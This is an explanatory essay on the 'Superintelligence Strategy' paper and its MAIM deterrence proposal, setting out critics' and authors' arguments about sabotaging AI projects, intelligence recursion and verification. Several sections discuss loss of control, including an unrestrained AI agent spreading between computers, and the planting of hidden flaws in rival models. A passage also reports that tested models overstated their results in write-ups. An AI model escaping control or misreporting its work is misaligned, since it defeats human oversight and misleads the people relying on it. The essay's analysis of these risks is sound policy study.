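# "Superintelligence Strategy" by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

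## The paper and the dangers it responds to

A superintelligence would be an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out how governments should prepare for one, treating it as a national security problem of the same order as nuclear weapons. It proposes that states deter one another from using AI to seize dominance, mainly by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. States would also keep the most dangerous AI, and the chips it runs on, away from terrorists, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. Most of the attention has gone to the deterrent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction.

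### The authors and the two versions

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks was director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google and had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

Wang's position has changed the most since then. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and put Wang at the center of its AI effort (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He is now Meta's chief AI officer and heads its Superintelligence Labs, though he co-wrote a plan for restraining bids for superintelligence. Hendrycks still leads the Center for AI Safety. He also advised several AI companies on safety until November 2026, stopping only hours before he called for an indefinite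 pause on the biggest training runs, according to Constantin (2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Schmidt told a San Francisco conference in October 2026 that China trailed the United States in AI by about six months, down from one to two years not long before, and that China was not America's enemy (China Daily, 2026, *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型*). If Schmidt is right about the gap, each country has more reason to worry about the other's next step than it had when the paper came out.

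The paper exists in a standard version of about ten pages and an "Expert Version" of just over thirty. Hendrycks and colleagues posted the Expert Version as a preprint on March 7, 2025, and revised it on April 14. It contains most of the detailed argument, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* recommends it to people who work on policy. Its wording differs in at least one important place from the summary in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's post announcing the paper. In the summary, states may "preventively sabotage" competing AI projects, whereas in the Expert Version they may threaten to do so. The difference matters because no state has to carry out the sabotage if deterrence works.

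### Nuclear deterrence in brief

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the nuclear standoff in which any first strike would bring devastating retaliation. It depends on each side having a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack, for instance on submarines, to destroy the attacker afterwards, so that neither side gains by striking first. MAD is a case of deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening harm beyond the act's failure, such as the destruction of the attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as a good missile shield does. A threat to wreck a rival's AI project is closer to denial, since its first effect would be to make the project fail.

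### Rival states and superweapons

Hendrycks and colleagues name three dangers: rival states, terrorists and loss of control over AI. Their case about rival states starts with economics. They expect AI agents to do the work of skilled employees, so a country could turn capital into labor by buying chips. National power would then depend less on population and more on how many advanced chips a country has and how capable its AI is. A country that fell behind would grow weaker relative to its rivals, a familiar kind of harm.

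The less familiar danger is a superweapon, which "Superintelligence Strategy" defines as an AI-enabled breakthrough that gives one state a decisive military advantage, possibly by surprise. The paper distinguishes two tiers. The lower tier, "subnuclear dominance," would let a state overpower its adversaries in everything short of nuclear war. Examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure and a new generation of drones. The victim could still answer with nuclear missiles, so mutual assured destruction (MAD) would survive. The higher tier is a strategic monopoly, one state's complete dominance over all others, including nuclear-armed rivals, which would require a superweapon that breaks MAD.

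To break MAD, a state has to take away its rival's second strike. "Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of a "transparent ocean", where AI could pick out submarines from sensor data. Submarines are the safest part of a nuclear arsenal because adversaries struggle to find them. Similar tracking could expose mobile launchers on land. Missile defense could also undermine MAD, because a state that can shoot down whatever survives its first strike has little to fear from retaliation. Better tracking makes missile defense easier. If a country has 500 warheads and its attacker can find and destroy 95% of them before launch, the attacker's missile shield only has to stop the remaining 25.

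Hendrycks concedes in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that undermining MAD is a high bar, but the argument doesn't require certainty. A government that sees even a modest chance of losing its nuclear deterrent has a reason to stop the project that threatens it. It also has to act before the superweapon exists, because afterward it may have nothing left to threaten with. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect powerful states to refuse to accept a large lag in AI, and the rest of their plan follows from that refusal.

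### Terrorists

Small groups have so far lacked the expertise for the worst weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will supply the missing expertise by guiding a group through designing a pathogen, buying materials and releasing it. Their most extreme case is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. Biologists have warned against making them at all. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that AI hackers could attack power grids and water systems.

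"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that access to the same AI will probably not be enough for defenders to keep up in these areas. A pathogen can spread faster than people can develop and distribute a vaccine, and the operators of old industrial systems are slow to install fixes. The threat of retaliation does not help much either. Hendrycks writes in the announcement post that great powers can deter each other, but non-state actors "cannot be subject to robust deterrence." The plan therefore has a separate part that would restrict access to chips and models.

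### Loss of control and intelligence recursion

Loss of control could come gradually, as companies and armed forces hand decisions to AI because competitors do, until taking the decisions back becomes impractical. It could also come from a single AI agent that somebody releases without restraints and that spreads from computer to computer. "Superintelligence Strategy" gives most weight to a third route, which it calls an intelligence recursion. This is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems together design the next generation, rather than AI helping human researchers.

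The paper's example starts with one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which by simple multiplication gives the output of a million human researchers working around the clock. Progress would not speed up a millionfold, because experiments still take time and chips. "Superintelligence Strategy" supposes only a tenfold speedup overall, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year and leaves a great deal of room for such bottlenecks. The example does assume an AI that can do the whole job without people, and enough chips to run all the copies.

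If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next and the gains do not soon level off, the result is what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. People would then have to supervise systems that change faster than anyone can study them, and they might not get a second try. Wang, who now runs a large AI program, made an argument close to the 2025 paper's in November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model. He wrote that models were clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement," as Lichtenberg reports.

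A recursion is also the fastest way to gain a strategic monopoly, because the first state to complete one might get superintelligence, and with it superweapons, well before any other. Rivals have reason to fear such a project whether or not the state keeps control of what it builds. The Center for AI Safety newsletter presents this as a dilemma, in which a state that controls its superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security, and one that loses control puts everyone's security at stake.

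"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivalry could lead leaders to accept double-digit percentage risks of losing control. A leader who expects a competitor to attempt a recursion anyway does not see restraint as safe, because the competitor may win, or may lose control with consequences for everyone. Suppose a leader considers either outcome as bad as losing control at home, and puts the chance of one or the other at 50% if their own country holds back. If racing would prevent both outcomes, that leader will prefer to race at any risk of losing control below 50%.

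"Superintelligence Strategy" compares this with the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Some of its physicists wondered whether the first test might set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, set the highest acceptable chance at about three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that. The comparison is somewhat loose, since physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn and nobody can calculate the odds of losing control of a superintelligence. But it shows how much more risk competition could lead people to accept. The paper does not rule out a recursion forever, but says that if humanity ever attempts one, it should do so with extensive preparation and oversight, and without a race.

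### Three strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues assess how well three existing proposals address these dangers. One, the hands-off strategy, would put no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters oppose mandatory testing for weapons capabilities and export controls on chips, and they want American companies to keep publishing model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter a model. They believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers, so wide access does little harm. Hendrycks and colleagues think this belief is wrong for biological weapons and critical infrastructure, and they do not consider the hands-off approach a credible security strategy.

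Under the moratorium strategy, developers would voluntarily stop advancing AI, either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous capability such as hacking. "Superintelligence Strategy" objects that militaries want exactly those capabilities. A treaty would not help without verification, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

This passage reads differently since Hendrycks called for a pause in November 2026. According to Constantin, he said that he used to favor narrow technical rules, but that AI companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. His pause would cover only the biggest training runs. It would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, objected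 on the same panel that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state." The paper dismisses voluntary halts, while Hendrycks now wants politicians to act, so the two positions don't flatly contradict each other. But the risk of secret work abroad, which the paper raises, also applies to a pause imposed by law in one country, so such a pause would still need some way of checking on rivals.

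The monopoly strategy would concentrate AI development in one project that reaches superintelligence first. An international consortium is one variant, but *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses its criticism on an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, proposed in November 2024. The idea also had support in the executive branch. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race the "new Manhattan Project" in March 2025, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). When the paper came out, Nolan (2025) led with its opposition to such a project in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

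The main objection is that China would attack the project's datacenters before it succeeded, because China would expect the project to end in either its own subjugation or a loss of control over the AI. Satellites would make the datacenters easy to find. The work would also be hard to keep secret. Many researchers at American labs have backgrounds or family in rival countries, Hendrycks notes in the announcement post, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Protecting the work from a superpower's spies would take so much time and money that it would slow the project down.

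"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its alternative the Multipolar Strategy. The strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, following the Cold War model of deterrence, nonproliferation and containment. The name fits the aim of a world where several great powers have advanced AI and none can use it to rule the others.

### What the plan assumes

The deterrence argument has a compact form in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China therefore takes action against the American project. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war. IAPS also separates two conclusions that readers tend to run together: that the United States will not in fact build superintelligence alone, and that a slow joint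 advance under mutual threat is the safest path and worth bringing about. The full plan rests on a longer list of assumptions:

1. AI can improve fast enough, most likely through a recursion, to give one state a lead that others cannot close.
2. Such a lead can become military power great enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, or can end in a loss of control that harms every state.
3. Rival governments will recognize these possibilities while they still have time to act.
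4. They can detect a dangerous project, and can tell it apart from the ordinary commercial and military use of AI that the plan encourages.
5. They can disable or seriously delay the project, and would rather do so than live with the risk.
6. The state behind the project will give way, and neither side will let sabotage grow into a major war.
7. Great powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and advanced AI will go on needing specialized chips that governments can count and track.

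## How the threat of sabotage is meant to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for deterrence on the grounds that a rival's superintelligence is dangerous whether or not the rival can control it. Better safety research would therefore only partly reassure other states. If American engineers proved that their AI would always follow orders, China could stop worrying about an accident, but it might still fear what the AI would be ordered to do. Promises would not help much either. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write, for example, that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

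So rivals have a motive to interfere, and "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that they also have the means. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in datacenters so large and hot that they are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A government planning a bid for a strategic monopoly must therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it is finished, which gives it little reason to begin. This deterrence can work without a signed agreement, but only if states understand that rivals could sabotage such a project.

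One determined rival is enough to threaten an American AI project, so an understanding between Washington and Beijing would not by itself make the project safe. IAPS points out that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI.

Each side also threatens the others, which makes the threat "mutual". In an ordinary race, each side tries to speed itself up and slow the other down, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that mutual deterrence slows both.

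### The escalation ladder

The paper arranges the possible responses on an escalation ladder. The first rung is espionage, which a government uses to learn what a rival is building and whether there is anything to stop. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade a project so that its results disappoint. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while the operators struggled to understand what was going wrong. The third rung is overt cyberattacks on a project. The fourth is physical strikes on datacenters, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider "likely unnecessary." The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack.

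The lower rungs matter a great deal to the plan because a state can use them without starting a war, but they may not stay usable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AIs do more of the work and error checking. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at disabling AI projects through cyberattacks, so that leaders who feel they must act have an option short of missiles.

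### Why the authors think projects cannot be shielded

A state could try to escape the threat by burying its datacenters. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years, and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling a giant underground supercomputer is a hard engineering problem, and replacing its chips when better ones come out would be even harder. The site would still depend on outside power and on staff whom a rival could blackmail. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction, or threaten something else the owner values until work stopped.

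I would not put much weight on the money.

A superpower could afford to spend several hundred billion dollars on a project it expected to decide the balance of power. The years of delay are a more serious obstacle, because a competitor that kept building above ground could pull ahead.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues believe a rough version of MAIM already exists but could break down through misunderstanding or a determined effort to escape it. They propose remedies that draw heavily on the Cold War.

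"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a clarified escalation ladder: governments would tell one another which responses they regard as milder or more severe, and what might trigger them. A state that discovers a cyberattack on a datacenter should then be able to recognize it as a limited move against one AI project rather than the opening of a war.

**Remote datacenters.** Nuclear powers put many of their missile silos far from cities. If large AI datacenters were also built in remote places, a strike on one would kill fewer people, and the conflict would be easier to keep from escalating.

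States would agree not to fortify their biggest AI projects against sabotage. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defenses. Both sides agreed to stay vulnerable because a good shield could tempt its owner to strike first. The precedent is mixed, since the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

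**Inspections and AI verifiers.** A state that can sabotage a rival's AI project has leverage to demand inspections. These would help it tell a destabilizing project from a datacenter that only runs chatbots, so it would not have to rely on spies or attack out of suspicion. Human inspectors might learn secrets, so an AI verifier could instead examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied. Hendrycks says in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that this report could be as small as a single bit. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats such verifiers as speculative.

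**Joint off-switches.** These would give rivals an agreed way to halt a project without attacking it.

A government can take some of these measures alone, such as choosing a remote site or describing its own escalation ladder, but inspections and off-switches require rivals to trust each other enough to cooperate. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a sequence in which states start with their own spying and sabotage and later move to verification, because the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to agree to it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also argues that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage, and that states could deliberately increase both.

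The advice against hardening has met the most resistance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody can launch a successful first strike against it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI ecosystem. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure and protect all of it.

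Hendrycks's announcement post suggests securing AI companies against terrorists and disloyal insiders without trying to keep out a superpower. IAPS similarly concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. This compromise depends on a superpower's hackers being far more capable than everyone else, but "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that AI will narrow that gap.

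If the standoff holds, it gives states more time. Hendrycks and colleagues ultimately envision a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. Rivals would then have less reason to sabotage the work, because they could watch it and would gain from its success.

### Whether superintelligence would bring domination

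All of this depends on superintelligence being worth fighting over. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that it would give one state control of the world. First, AI may keep advancing without sudden jumps, so that no state gets far ahead. They estimate that China is about six months behind the United States. Second, China could steal the leading model, and they think it would very likely succeed if it tried. Third, nuclear powers could protect their arsenals well enough to keep a credible second strike.

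Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead of months into an enormous gap. If a recursion fits a decade of progress into a year, as in the paper's example, a state that started six months before its rival would be five years of ordinary progress ahead by the time the rival began. This holds only if the speedup arrives quickly and does not soon run out.

Theft is harder to answer, because a rival that can copy the leader's model every few weeks may never fall far behind, and then it has no need to attack. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who appears to have worked on the paper suggested counting theft as a kind of maiming attack, since it also closes the gap. This stretches the term, because theft leaves the victim's project undamaged. IAPS makes the better counterargument that China has fewer chips, so it might not keep up even with the same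 model. That handicap would be severe in a recursion, since the number of chips limits how many AI researchers a state can run.

Neither side can prove its case about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. IAPS notes that states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even an exotic attack, such as swarms of tiny drones jamming missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. Hendrycks and Khoja count advanced missile defense among the possible superweapons, and a good enough defense could stop the remaining warheads. They put more weight on the argument that a state with vastly better AI would develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else, which is plausible but impossible to check in advance. A government might well spy on or hack a rival's project over a modest chance of losing its deterrent, but it would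 need to be much more confident of the threat before firing missiles at a nuclear power.

Mazarr disputes the idea of a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, because scientific discoveries will still need validating and goods will still need manufacturing. A recursion could speed up the steps in software, but it would speed up manufacturing and testing less, so a lead in AI might take years to become a military lead.

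The argument for MAIM is strongest if a dangerous lead takes months or years to build. IAPS observes that if progress is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead.

### Whether rivals would recognize the danger

Even a real threat of sabotage can go unnoticed. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at datacenters as outrageous. Leaders would have to be very confident in an unprecedented idea to reverse that.

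Mowshowitz specifies that MAIM needs common knowledge, meaning that each power must believe that at least one other takes superintelligence seriously, will try to stop it, and will either succeed or escalate to total war. North Korea's example gives some reason to doubt that this condition would hold, because it built nuclear weapons after gambling, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to prevent it.

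Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when the stakes are low. They also expect norms to change once the stakes are clear, as they did with nuclear weapons, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They cite American action against Iran's nuclear program as a precedent. North Korea, however, succeeded in building nuclear weapons. Neither country is a superpower, so the two cases provide little evidence about whether China would attack a project in the United States, or the United States a project in China.

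The evidence from 2026 is limited. Mazarr found early in the year that neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms. Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. By September, Gunitsky (2026) reported in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister had written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That is somewhat closer to the alarm that MAIM requires, but fear for infrastructure is still much weaker than fear of subjugation.

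### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work, and ask whether MAIM meets them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| Visibility | The victim sees missiles coming in time to react | Hidden or scattered work may escape notice, and outsiders may misjudge its power |
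| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI attacks could imitate another state or have no clear operator |
| Surviving ability to retaliate | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether defenses would survive an advanced AI attack |
| Effective retaliation | The attacker cannot intercept the reply | Sabotage may fail, and the owner can rebuild or move the work |
| Control | Weapons stay inert until people launch them | Advanced AI may escape human control |
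| Mutual understanding | Both sides know how the standoff works | States do not yet operate on MAIM's principles |

They judge that MAIM lacks the red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and they put question marks against the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM rests on preemption, whereas MAD rests on retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state disables a project because it sees danger coming, so MAIM needs neither a surviving ability to retaliate nor attribution. A developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it. Mazarr accepts that MAIM rests on preemption but considers this a defect. He argues that nuclear peace came from neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, and that MAIM "inverts" that logic by relying on a first strike to keep order.

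The reply removes the condition about surviving retaliation. It is less convincing on attribution, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and the victim might mistake anonymous sabotage for a software fault. The control condition may even count in MAIM's favor, since the fear of a runaway AI gives other states another reason to stop the project. But preemption depends at least as much as retaliation on a recognizable danger, visibility into the rival's work and a successful attack. The commenter who defends the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article concedes that limited visibility and unreliable sabotage make MAIM less stable than MAD. The commenter thinks these problems are minor while security is poor and large datacenters are few, but that states will have to deal with them later.

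### Forecast or recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney also complain that they cannot tell whether the paper predicts MAIM or recommends it. It does both. It calls MAIM the default regime, which is a forecast, and then advises states on how to maintain it. In the paper's FAQ, Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. This fits the Expert Version, in which states threaten sabotage, but states following the advice would still have to prepare for attacks they hope never to carry out. CAIS AF, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, was blunter in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, which describes the paper as "a call to action."

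The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article admits that the paper could have been clearer, and separates its forecast from its recommendation. The forecast is that states can already watch and cripple large AI projects, and will want to if a rival gets far enough ahead. The recommendation is that states should keep such projects vulnerable even as technology makes them easier to hide or defend.

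The distinction matters most to whichever country is ahead. If sabotage is coming anyway, the United States gives up little by agreeing to stay vulnerable, because it could not have won the race unhindered. If sabotage is unlikely, agreeing to stay vulnerable means giving up a real advantage. A reader who selected Hendrycks's announcement for the Alignment Forum's curated list suspected that the paper blurred the two on purpose, presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable to help bring it about. Deterrence does become more likely to work as more governments believe in it, so this is not necessarily a flaw in the theory, but it is a reason to treat the word "default" with care.

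Delaney later quantified the forecast for IAPS. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that it will then attack, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal judgments, and they may understate MAIM's chances because the second step counts only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, whereas a threat that worked perfectly would involve no attacks. Still, 25% is much too low for MAIM to be considered the default.

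MAIM could be worth pursuing even if the forecast is low. Delaney compares a MAIM standoff that ends in nuclear war, one that ends in a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape control without a long delay could accept some risk of war to get that delay, but a person who thinks the control problem is manageable and much prefers a world led by the United States to one shared with China has little reason to take that risk.

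## Whether the threat would deter

A rival can believe in the threat of sabotage and still decide to race. David Abecassis explains why in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI does not object to force in principle. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue datacenter. Abecassis's complaint is that MAIM, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe it, probably would not stop anyone. He gives seven conditions for a deterrent to work:

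1. A state cannot take the unwanted step without crossing a red line.
2. Its rivals can monitor that line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They have the means to carry out their threat.
5. They have the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the state could gain.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

### Red lines

The paper's main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the research on its successors. MIRI considers this line too late, because a state whose AI can already do such research could soon start using it, leaving rivals little time to respond. The line is also unclear, because a developer can hand slightly more of the work to AI each month without giving rivals an obvious moment to attack. Strategists call this tactic salami slicing. IAPS notes that a government could do the same with computing power, by making each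 training run a little bigger than the last.

Abecassis doubts that it would help much to draw the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools.

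Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that automation is gradual. Epoch AI, a research group, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. There is no reason to expect all of them to reach 5 on the same day.

No one has shown that AI can do the whole job of AI research, either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether leading models could invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two case studies. Agents handled all the engineering in both, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

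So the line, as the paper draws it, probably hasn't been crossed yet. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that specializes in testing AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. If specialists who can run the models struggle to measure these abilities, a foreign intelligence service will struggle more. The material it steals could also mislead it, because the models in Owen and Bye's test overstated their results when they wrote them up.

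Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws also rely on imprecise words like "reasonable". But they concede that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would be too vague a threshold.

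Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that a vague threshold can still deter. But in their cyberattack example only the threshold is uncertain, since everyone would know that the power had gone out. A government watching a foreign AI company may be unsure both what would count as an intelligence recursion and what the company is doing, and the vagueness of the threshold makes the second problem worse.

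### What rivals can see

Jason Ross Arnold describes that second problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Arnold thinks the paper relies too heavily on chips, datacenters and computing power, which are relatively easy to track. A better algorithm could matter just as much and wouldn't show up in a satellite photograph. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers spent on comparable systems, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

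Progress may also come in spurts too fast for intelligence agencies to interpret, and it may come from any of a dozen or more American companies or their Chinese competitors. Arnold expects Chinese companies to be harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the state, although many publish their models, which makes their progress easier to track. Governments could spread false information to make their programs look less advanced. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it, so the rival has no reason to regard the spying as harmless.

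Arnold worries about two kinds of mistake. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. American agencies might also miss a new design until it was too late to act. A government that expects permanent subjugation if it misses a real threat will tend to attack on thin evidence, and a rival that knows this has a reason to attack first.

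Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence because frightened states would miscalculate with or without MAIM. They add that the paper's proposals for communication and inspection would at least help. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the deterrent would work while visibility remains poor.

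Inspections are supposed to improve visibility, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular. States would obtain inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crossed the line, yet they could not enforce that threat until they had inspections to check whether the rival had crossed it. According to Abecassis, one way around this is to threaten targets that are easy to see, such as ordinary datacenters or assets unrelated to AI. He calls this blackmail and expects states to resist it.

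Governments could still break out of this circle. They already spy on one another's AI companies, and partial knowledge might justify mild sabotage, which might be enough to get a rival to accept a limited first inspection. But they would be making their earliest and least practiced moves when each side knew least about the other.

The two governments now have somewhere to discuss this. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS also warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, and wants the United States to build a technically sophisticated way of tracking it.

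### How strong the threat must be

Even if rivals can see a clear line, the threat must outweigh the prize to deter them. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how hard that is.

Let G be what a state gains from a successful race, compared with holding back. Let L be what it loses, again compared with holding back, if rivals wreck its project. P is any further punishment, and q is the probability that the sabotage works. On average, racing brings the state

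(1 − q)G − q(L + P),

which is positive unless q exceeds G/(G + L + P).

| Threat | G | L | P | Racing pays unless sabotage works more often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage that costs a little more than restraint | 100 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| The same sabotage with heavy punishment | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Sabotage that costs no more than restraint | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The bottom row is the objection that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, shortly after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. They argue that a state loses its AI program whether it halts development or is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going.

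That is probably too pessimistic. Under the plan, a state that holds back gives up only the recursion. It keeps its datacenters, its commercial models and most of its military AI. It could lose some of these in an attack, so L is more than zero. But without extra punishment, L would have to be as large as G to bring the threshold down to 50%, and a state seems unlikely to fear losing some datacenters as much as it values world dominance.

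MIRI doubts that sabotage could succeed close to 91% of the time. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in different makes and are spread across sites with different operators, who can turn off the power if they notice an attack. It is also hard to hit enough targets with missiles. Mazarr goes further, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

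If so, sabotage will usually delay a project rather than end it. A delay can still be enough when the aim is to prevent a decisive lead. A country that is six months behind may only need its rival to lose six months. Abecassis thinks delay alone would not deter a state that believes its survival is at stake, and that rivals would threaten wider punishment instead, which is more likely to escalate. IAPS suggests an easier option. China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then be unwilling to use those models for military work.

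Hendrycks and Khoja reply to both MIRI and RAND that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. Rivals would apply pressure in stages and reserve their harshest threats for a recursion, and this approach might push the racer toward safer methods. The racer would have to spend money protecting its project even if no attack came. If it fortified the project and refused to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions, which other states could use to justify stronger measures.

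In the example, spending 20 on protection would lower the 91% threshold to 73%. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to work, so the racer could end up better off. The argument about exposure has a similar weakness, because a country might harden its datacenters to race, to guard against terrorists, or to follow Mazarr's advice. The reply also makes a weaker claim for MAIM than the original did, since pressure that slows a racer has not deterred it.

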